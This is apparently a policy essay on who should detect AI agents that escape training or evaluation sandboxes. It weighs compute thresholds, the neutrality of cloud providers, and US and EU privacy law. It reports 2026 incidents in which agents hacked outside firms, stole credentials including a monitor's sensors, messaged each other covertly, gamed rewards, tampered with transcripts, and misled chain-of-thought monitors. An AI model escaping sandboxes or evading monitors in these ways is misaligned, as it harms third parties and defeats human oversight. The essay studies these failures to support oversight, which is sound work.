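California came close to adopting duties that would have covered American customers too. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large models that also placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer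 was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which places duties on the developers of the most advanced models but not on the operators of computing clusters.

### How far ROME was from the threshold

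ROME is a useful test of Newsom's objection. A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to change the parameter. ROME is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so only these "active" parameters count. *Let It Flow* reports about 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion.

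The ROME team started from an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3, and continued its pre-training in two stages, on about 500 billion and then 300 billion tokens. The estimate for those two stages is therefore:

6 × 3 billion × 800 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 7,000 times the compute used in ROME's continued pre-training. Heim and colleagues' estimate of the hardware needed to reach the threshold implies that ROME's continued pre-training needed the equivalent of about nine H100 chips running for 90 days.

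The estimate leaves out the original training of Qwen3, the later fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning during which the firewall alerts arose. Alibaba's Qwen team says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which by the same formula comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 operations for a model with 3 billion active parameters. Including that training would still leave ROME about 150 times below the threshold. The reinforcement learning would have had to use thousands of times more computation than the continued pre-training to make up the difference, which is hard to believe for a model of this size.

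So ROME would have fallen far below the order's threshold for reporting, even if an American provider had hosted it. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, would not have made any difference either.

A government could lower the threshold, but it would have to lower it to about 10^22 to catch ROME's continued pre-training. The rules would then reach university groups and small companies renting a few chips for a few months, and the cost argument from banking would become much more serious. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to capture every AI model because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful.

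### What a name and a number can reveal

Identity checks would help most after something had gone wrong. If an agent on a rented machine attacks another company, the victim may see only an IP address belonging to a cloud provider. A provider that has verified its customer can reach the developer quickly, and its records can help investigators work out who was responsible. Heim and colleagues list such tracing among the main purposes of record keeping. Verified contact details would also make ordinary abuse alerts more useful, because fewer would go to email addresses that nobody reads.

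The checks might also obstruct an agent that tried to rent its own machines. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they suggest verifying that anyone who gets access to computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme would check only very large customers, and an agent might need just a few machines. The Commerce Department's rule would have covered small accounts too, although providers wouldn't have had to verify customers who appeared to be American. ROME's agent didn't need an account, because it mined cryptocurrency on chips that its developers already had.

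From records of the size of training runs, a government could learn which developers were working on the largest models, including some that might prefer not to disclose it. Officials could then ask those developers how they test their models and confine their agents. The records would be especially useful if a company had left a large run out of its own reports.

None of these records would change when an agent left its sandbox. While ROME's agent was mining, the customer's name, the account and the number of chips could have stayed the same. The mining might even have counted towards the team's training total, because a provider that multiplies chips by hours doesn't know what the chips are calculating.

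A compute threshold can also put the duty on the wrong company. If a developer rents its AI chips and its sandbox machines from different providers, the chip provider would have to report the run. The sandbox provider, which carries the agent's outside connections, would supply too little computation to meet any threshold.

Heim and colleagues listed disabling an out-of-control AI system, such as one that spreads like a computer worm, as something an enforcer might do. But they concluded that, without seeing the customer's code or data, providers could not yet act against a particular model and could only suspend the whole account.

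The Commerce Department came closest to a duty based on behavior when it asked the public whether providers should have to send the government "red flags", which it defined as patterns or activities that may indicate malicious activity online. Port scanning or an unexplained tunnel from a training server could fit that description, whether the customer used nine chips or 60,000. Such a duty would depend on the abuse alerts that providers already produce.

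## The case for keeping providers out of customers' work

A duty to pass on abuse alerts would make a cloud provider an informant on its own customers. Some civil-liberties groups and customers think a company that rents out machines should not have that role. They rarely object when a provider defends its own network against attack, but they worry about a provider reading its customers' work or deciding which work may continue.

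### Infrastructure companies as censors

Free-speech advocates developed this argument for websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, calls the companies a website needs to stay online, such as network operators and hosts, "the stack". Its campaign site, Protect the Stack, argues that these companies should nearly always stay out of "content policing", because many of them have little contact with the people their decisions affect and a mistake can be hard or impossible to fix. When the site launched, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, added that such interventions often cause collateral damage, mostly to less powerful groups.

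Much of the damage comes from penalties that affect more than the offending material. A social network can delete one post, while a hosting company may have to take down the whole site. An essay on the technology blog Techdirt contrasts losing a Facebook post with going offline because Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, has withdrawn its service. Similarly, if a cloud provider suspended an AI developer's whole account over one agent, the developer's other training runs and any finished product running there would also stop.

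Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. A provider with a contractual power to stop "dangerous" training could use it against a model that expresses unpopular political opinions, or against one that a government wants gone. Another essay on Techdirt compares infrastructure companies to plumbers. People might hire a plumber to repair a pump, but they wouldn't want one checking their water every minute who could shut it off indefinitely, with no way to appeal.

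The comparison also suggests where neutrality should end. A plumber who saw water pouring into the flat below would turn it off, whatever the water was for. An agent scanning another customer's machines is closer to that leak than to speech, so blocking the scan doesn't censor the customer. EFF's argument is about expression, which makes it a much stronger objection to a provider judging what a model may learn than to a provider stopping an attack.

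Companies in the stack also don't all have an equal claim to neutrality. An essay on EFF's site argues that a business should call itself infrastructure only if it is crucial to keeping someone online, and that Cloudflare sometimes isn't. EFF noted in another post that Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, replaced its lost protection against attacks with adapted open-source software. A university group that loses a few dozen rented chips can usually find others, but a developer with tens of thousands under one contract would have far more trouble, and a wrongful suspension would do it far more harm.

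### Secrets and second uses

Customers also have a commercial objection to inspection. Their training data, code and model weights are usually trade secrets, which the law protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Each inspector with access could leak this material or have their account stolen. Heim and colleagues want providers to protect customers' models and also check up on customers, but those jobs would conflict if checking meant opening the files. Some customers would also be showing their secrets to a company that sells competing models.

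The files may also contain other people's private information. A hospital might train a model on patients' notes, or a bank might train an agent on customers' emails. Deleting the training data afterwards doesn't always remove this information, because models can memorise parts of it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

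This concern is about as old as rented computing. When Congress was updating its wiretapping laws, a committee of the U.S. Senate (1986) argued that a business's "privacy or proprietary interest" in its information should not change because an outside computer company held it. It feared that under the law then in force, the Constitution might not protect such information at all, and that the company could do little to resist demands for it.

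When a company collects records for one purpose, other people also tend to want them for different purposes. Google's Location History feature recorded where phone users had been, and many used it as a personal journal. Police then began asking Google for data on every phone near a crime scene. After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, investigators found 19 devices in the area and at first wanted further data and account information for all of them. They settled for nine "only because Google insisted" on a narrower request, according to the US Supreme Court opinion quoted in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale.

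Logs of a training server's connections could attract the same sort of interest from a rival suing over patents, or from a government that wants to know which startups are buying data abroad. Deleting logs quickly would reduce the risk but make slow or intermittent misbehavior harder to detect. The ROME team, for example, needed old records to find the cause of its alerts.

### What the law permits

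Lawyers generally distinguish between content and records about it. For a training run, content includes the data, code, weights and commands. Network records show which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. The main legal limits treat the two differently, except for the EU's ban on general monitoring.

| Source of the limit | Network records | Content |
|---|---|---|
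| Typical cloud contract | The provider may use them to run and secure its service | The provider may open it only for limited reasons, such as running the service or obeying the law |
| Stored Communications Act (US) | The provider may share them with private parties, but needs an exception to give them to a government | The provider needs an exception to share it with any outsider |
| Fourth Amendment (US) | Officials can often get them without a warrant | Officials usually need a warrant, unless a private party has already made the same search |
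| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Where they identify people, the provider may use them for security as far as necessary | Where it includes personal data, the provider normally acts only on the customer's instructions |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor | Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor |

Contracts vary more than the table shows. AWS promises in its standard agreement not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law, whereas Nebius reserves the right to copy a virtual machine's memory after a violation. A customer with a strict contract could sue a provider that read its training data just to check for safety problems. But the provider could change the contract for future customers, so this limit lasts only as long as customers insist on it.

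#### Looking and telling

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly restricts what a provider may disclose. The Act also makes it a crime to break into a communications service and obtain stored messages, but exempts access that the provider authorises. A provider that opened a customer's files might break its contract without committing that crime.

Passing the contents to an outsider is harder. A provider that serves the public may do so with the customer's consent, or when it is "necessarily incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property. It may also inform the authorities in good faith of an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Another exception lets it give the police apparent evidence of a crime, but only if it came across the material inadvertently, so a provider that had deliberately searched training runs would struggle to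 rely on that exception.

If an escaping agent attacks the provider's network, it threatens the provider's property, so the provider could probably use the property exception to disclose whatever is needed to stop the attack. The exception fits less well when an agent mines cryptocurrency on chips the customer has paid for, because it's much less clear what the provider loses.

The rules for network records are looser. A provider may give records without content "to any person other than a governmental entity", according to FindLaw's list of exceptions. It could therefore tell another cloud company about a suspicious connection, or send the record to a private monitoring group of the kind Bollinger and colleagues propose. It would need consent, an emergency or some other exception to volunteer the same record to a government safety institute. Congress was more worried about informal state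 surveillance than about companies exchanging data, so customers have less privacy from the industry than they might expect.

The act may not cover everything in a training run, because Congress was thinking of email and remote data processing. Its protection for rented computing extends to material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent in, which could include weights trained on uploaded data. But the protection applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access the content for purposes beyond storage and processing. A contract that let the provider read training data for safety research might weaken the customer's protection against disclosure.

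Separate rules apply to traffic in transit. Under the wiretapping section of the U.S. Code (2023), a provider's staff may intercept communications when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The section bans random monitoring only by companies that carry "wire communications", which roughly means voice calls. The exception for necessary interception easily covers ordinary abuse filtering, but it probably doesn't cover recording all of a customer's traffic to learn how its model is developing.

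#### When a provider becomes an arm of the state

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to a private company, but it does when the company acts as the government's "instrument or agent". Courts have worked out when a company counts as one largely in cases about child sexual abuse material, which many online services scan for.

In February 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak*, the case of a man convicted after Google scanned his photo account for child sexual abuse material. He argued that federal law had in effect made Google a police agent. The court disagreed because Google had scanned the files on its own initiative and had a business reason to keep such material off its service, and the police became involved only after Google sent a report. The court also relied partly on the federal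 law itself, which requires companies to report this material when they find it but expressly does not require them to look for it. Many federal courts had already relied on the same disclaimer.

Heim and colleagues cite laws on this material as one precedent for regulating cloud providers and say these laws impose duties "to detect and report", but the US federal law requires only reporting. Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls this "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching". A law that followed this pattern would make providers report the sandbox alerts they already receive, but would not make them scan training machines. One drawback is that a provider can avoid filing reports by no longer looking for anything to report.

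Government encouragement can also make a private company an agent of the government. The Wisconsin court contrasted Google's position with a 1989 case, *Skinner*, in which railroads tested employees for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The rules didn't require every test, but employees couldn't refuse one and the companies couldn't bargain the tests away, so the US Supreme Court treated the railroads as agents of the government. Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, a provider would have needed active monitoring for malicious use and internal investigations to qualify for the exemption from identity checks, according to Morrison Foerster. A customer facing prosecution could argue that this reward for searching made the provider an agent, though the argument would be weaker than in *Skinner* because providers already monitor for abuse for their own reasons.

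Even a provider that counts as an agent of the government may be allowed to search without a warrant. In *Skinner* the Supreme Court upheld the warrantless railroad tests because it thought they were a reasonable safety measure. Lawmakers could defend monitoring very large training runs in the same way. Their defense would be stronger if the monitoring was narrow and the government used the results more to prevent accidents than to prosecute people.

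The Ninth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, ruled that an officer had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported automatically, because no Google employee had looked at them first. In the Wisconsin case, an employee had viewed every file, so the police could repeat the search without a warrant. If courts treat training runs similarly, a provider could report that its software had flagged a machine, but the police would need a warrant to open an attached copy of the machine's disk. The rule gives providers that want to help the police a reason to have employees read the content first, which is what privacy advocates hope to avoid.

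The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened the protection of content in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. It held by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, even if the data covers only about two hours. The Court compared such data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, welcomed the decision as a significant win for digital privacy in *The Supreme Court Expands Privacy Rights*.

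A developer's code and training data look much like those documents. A list of the internet addresses that a training server contacted looks more like the dialed phone numbers that police could obtain without a warrant in an older case, which the Court did not overrule. WilmerHale points out that it is unsettled how far the Court's reasoning extends beyond location data. It may extend less easily to machines than to people, since the connections of a thousand sandboxes reveal little about anyone's private life.

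#### European limits

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cloud provider is normally a "processor" of the personal data (information about identifiable people) in a customer's files, so it must follow the customer's instructions unless the law requires otherwise. Opening a training set to look for signs of danger would usually fall outside those instructions. The provider has more freedom with its own security logs, because the regulation's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

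The GDPR also restricts the reuse of personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, which addresses privacy advocates' complaint about second uses. But it won't always help an AI developer, because a sandbox's address may not be personal data if it isn't linked to a person, and the regulation does not protect trade secrets as such.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers cloud hosting, bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A national law requiring every provider to inspect all its customers' training runs would probably breach that ban. The act still allows orders about specific cases, and it does not stop providers from investigating voluntarily, so the existing abuse alerts are lawful in Europe.

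### Could providers manage without reading content?

Supporters of oversight reply that providers can do much of it with the billing and usage records they already hold. For details those records don't show, Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing (hardware that keeps data unreadable to the machine's owner) may one day let customers prove facts about their training runs without revealing their code or data.

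There is a fairly strong argument that providers can detect an agent outside its sandbox without opening a customer's files, because network records can show suspicious traffic, though the provider will often have to ask what the traffic was for. But inspecting these records can still harm the customer, because they can show when a company has started a large run or which outside firms supply its data.

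A dispute between Microsoft and the Israeli military tested whether a provider could enforce its terms using this sort of evidence. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this type of use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate (Microsoft, 2025).

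On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Investigators had reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening any of the customer's content. They had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds that the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use of the services complied with the terms.

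So a provider can act against a powerful customer without reading its files. In this case the provider could also act selectively, disabling particular subscriptions while leaving many other contracts with the ministry running. That partly answers the worry that providers' tools are too blunt to target specific work, at least for customers that divide their work into separate subscriptions.

The case went much worse as a test of detection. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the recordings had reportedly been on Azure since 2022, and leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands. Microsoft would have had records of storage on that scale, yet a May 2025 review reported no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information Microsoft "could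 not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", and few training runs will have journalists investigating them.

Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have had some of the missing information. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, says Microsoft examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has since created an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. In cases like this one, a worried account manager might notice more than any analysis of storage bills.

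Because nobody examined the content, the investigation could not establish exactly what the unit had stored or how it had used the data. The suspension ended Microsoft's involvement but may have done little to end the surveillance, since the unit reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

The affair also complicates the case for strict neutrality. In May 2026, EFF joined Amnesty International and other groups in a letter urging Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business relationships tied to serious human rights abuses. EFF can reconcile this with its usual position, which is about policing speech and allows rare exceptions. But a provider that follows the letter's advice must learn something about how its customers use its machines and judge whether that use is acceptable.

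### Letting the customer keep the logs

Another reply is to let the provider's software monitor the work while the customer keeps the records. The AI developer Anthropic designed a system like this for businesses that use its Claude models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a conflict with customers that previously had "zero data retention", under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and the model's answers after analysing them. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping this data for 30 days because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

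Under the new arrangement, customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen passwords. Any warning goes to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic planned to introduce the arrangement gradually from autumn 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before the announcement, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

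The customers quoted in the announcement care a lot about secrecy. Factory, which builds coding agents, calls its customers' code and data "some of their most valuable intellectual property". A bank's representative was pleased that the bank would keep its own logs while Anthropic ran the detection. The seller chose these endorsements, but they suggest that many businesses object less to automated monitoring than to strangers keeping and reading the results.

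The system covers the use of finished models, so a cloud provider would have to adapt it for training runs. The provider could record each sandbox's connections in storage that the customer controls, run its detection software on those records, and send the customer any warnings. It would need no new right to read training data, and its employees would learn nothing about the model.

Customers would also have to handle the alerts themselves. As Help Net Security wrote in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Many small research groups, unlike banks, don't have security teams for this.

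A customer that holds the logs can ignore or delete them, and an agent that took over the customer's cloud account might delete them too. Cloud companies already sell storage that blocks changes for a set period, which would prevent deletion. Ignored warnings are harder to fix without telling someone outside the company. The provider could keep a record of when it sent each warning, without the underlying data, so that investigators could later check whether the customer had responded.

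## The case for leaving detection to developers

A customer that keeps its own logs and responds to its own alerts already does most of the detection. Supporters of the fourth position think developers should do all of it, because only developers can find out what an agent was trying to do. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their monitoring in August 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. How those break-ins were discovered is the best evidence so far on whether developers can monitor their own agents.

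### What a developer can see

A developer can read the transcript of a training run, which contains the agent's commands and their results. It can also read the model's chain of thought (the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts) and measure the model's internal activity as it produces each word. A cloud provider that only rents out the machines normally can't see any of this.

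Some warning signs are visible only to the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Its network traffic probably looked the same as before. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

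Developers are also better placed to interpret signals that a provider could see. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most monitoring tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make in such tests. Attacks on real targets happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anyone who didn't know the rules of the exercise would have struggled to tell them from the intended attacks.

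After an incident, a developer can search its old records on a scale that no outsider could match. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude models then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

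Anthropic could also restart a model partway through an incident, change the evidence it saw and check whether it acted differently. A cloud provider couldn't run that experiment even with perfect network records.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave two reasons for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

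For two weeks, OpenAI paused RL training of the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If a classifier finds something worrying, automated investigators with more computing power read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of the run. They look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.
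3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system bringing the activity to light.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

If both steps took their full time, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detected it. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

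OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models. Previously, it focused on its most advanced RL runs and its internal coding agents, and left some other runs that used tools unmonitored.

The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and in agent training it happens during the rollouts. *Let It Flow* cites measurements in which rollouts account for about 70% of the cost of training. At that share, monitoring every rollout would add about 14% to the bill (0.2 × 0.7), though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different systems. A leading company can afford that, but it could save a lot of money by monitoring less, and outsiders would bear much of the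 harm if an agent escaped.

Anthropic similarly paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks and built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a sandbox. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The version for training needed changes so that it wouldn't encourage the model to evade detection. If getting caught lowers the score, a model can raise its score either by behaving well or by hiding its misbehavior.

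### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Most of the 2026 incidents happened in evaluations, in which testers measure what a model can do without changing its weights. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model's task is to break into something, and testers often switch off its usual safeguards. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would leave its sandbox in ordinary training. They are more useful as evidence about detection, because developers can use much of the same equipment for training and evaluations. OpenAI, for instance, ran both on the same sandbox system.

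Three organisations have published detailed accounts: OpenAI, in a technical report on the Hugging Face incident; Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026); and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in its *Incident Report*.

| Activity | Who noticed first | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs: agents exchanged messages and reached the internet, from May 12 | An OpenAI team, in late May | The messages and the forbidden internet access | About two weeks |
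| OpenAI evaluation: agents took control of an internal server, June 26 | OpenAI's security staff, June 27 | A network alert about port scanning | About a day, then eight more before staff took the server offline |
| OpenAI evaluations: agents broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Its own detection of the intrusion | Five days at most; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
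| Anthropic evaluations: three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, July 24 | A review of 141,006 runs | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic evaluation: a fourth incident, in January | Anthropic, in August | Transcripts that the first review had missed | About seven months |
| AISI evaluation: 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs, July 25–28 | AISI's security team, July 28 | Unusual outbound traffic | Three days at most |

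Meta also had an incident, but its public account is a short statement, which Huo (2026) called vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches* reported that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular.

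#### OpenAI's missed warnings

The May episodes most resemble ROME, because they happened during RL training. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own, using the server as a message board. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. But the leaders handling a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

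OpenAI used the agents' chains of thought to measure how often they had probed its systems during one of these training runs. The rate rose over the run, and training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI had collected this evidence all along but analyzed it only after the Hugging Face incident.

A cloud provider might also raise an alert like the one on June 27. OpenAI's responders traced the port scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation, where it can look like part of an agent's task. They also found that agents were using the package server to pass messages. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

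On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. Staff investigating the next day found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had detected and contained the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

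At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool finally raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. This is a good reason to have at least one alarm on a network that the developer doesn't control. On July 20, OpenAI matched credentials its agents had taken to ones stolen in the Hugging Face attack.

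#### Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted the review, which began two days later. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review and identified three incidents on the second. Until then, it had watched some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

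Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the test environment, on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website in one of its tests (OpenAI, 2026). So OpenAI's disclosure indirectly led it to discover another incident of its own, through a competitor's review.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and wasn't monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

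In AISI's case, as in ROME's, the team learned where to look from a network alarm and what had happened from the agent's records. OpenAI's alerts in June and July also came from ordinary security tools. OpenAI wasn't running chain-of-thought monitoring on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident wasn't a failure of that monitoring.

### How far to trust an agent's reasoning

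OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its chain of thought. But OpenAI also used the incident to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behavior, so the next incident will be harder for the monitor to detect than this one.

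Raising useful alerts is also harder than recognising bad behavior in a single transcript. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because developers have to watch millions of runs. If a developer ran a million attempts a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would face 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, clearing them would take 50 hours of staff time a day. OpenAI's automated investigators may keep the number down, but the company hasn't published a false-alarm rate.

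More worryingly, Anthropic's own tests found that a model's chain of thought can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python package repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

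People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed they were attacking simulated targets. In September it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5, because the model seemed to have dismissed plenty of evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic admitted it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. Its staff had also mistaken some automated warnings about flawed training environments for false alarms.

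A monitor given only an agent's actions may therefore be a better first alarm than one also given the agent's reasoning. This slightly strengthens the case for outside detection, since an outsider could watch some actions without access to the model's reasoning. But Anthropic's stripped-down monitor still had every command and result, far more than a provider could learn from network traffic.

Anthropic has since found that its newer blocking monitors, built to catch sandbox escapes, reliably detect the behavior in these incidents. It hasn't shown how well the monitors work against models that know about them and try to evade them.

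The reasoning could also become less informative over time. Developers try not to score a model on its chain of thought, because doing so might teach the model to hide its thinking. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally scored the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, partly to rebuild the software that caused the problem.

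Agents may tamper with transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents had planted false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts outside investigators examined after the Hugging Face incident. The false outputs they saw were obvious tests of the technique. Agents also edited some logs, but the investigators found no successful changes to the records OpenAI used to produce the transcripts.

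Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also found that AI-written analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missed key details. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cited this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models. The criticism is fair but limited, because a monitor that wrongly explains an agent's behavior can still correctly flag it for human review.

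### What outsiders noticed

The developers' record is poor, but most outsiders did no better. Anthropic had reached two victims by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular, which built and ran the test environment, learned of the problem from its customer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. AISI's agent had created fake accounts on GitHub, and AISI reported the activity to GitHub.

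PyPI reacted fastest. Its automated security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, although 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. In AISI's case, a maintainer of the targeted software challenged the agent's code while the agent was still working, and refused to accept it despite pressure from the agent's fake identities.

PyPI removed a bad package and the maintainer rejected bad code, as they might have done with any human attacker, but neither response identified the people running the agent. Anthropic discovered the PyPI incident only when it reviewed its transcripts. A cloud provider is better placed to identify who is running an agent because it knows which customer is using a machine, but it would first have to notice the traffic itself or be told about the attack.

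OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't credit any of these discoveries to a cloud provider's abuse team, though some providers were in a position to see something. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster that OpenAI ran on a managed cloud service. They also used a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform, as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform had stayed secure, but OpenAI doesn't mention a warning from Modal.

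These accounts could have omitted an alert, and many cloud alerts come from products that the customer sets up and might describe as its own. Even so, supporters of provider monitoring cannot cite the 2026 incidents as new successes like ROME. The incidents weaken the claim that developers will catch problems by themselves, but they don't show that providers would have caught them.

### Outside auditors

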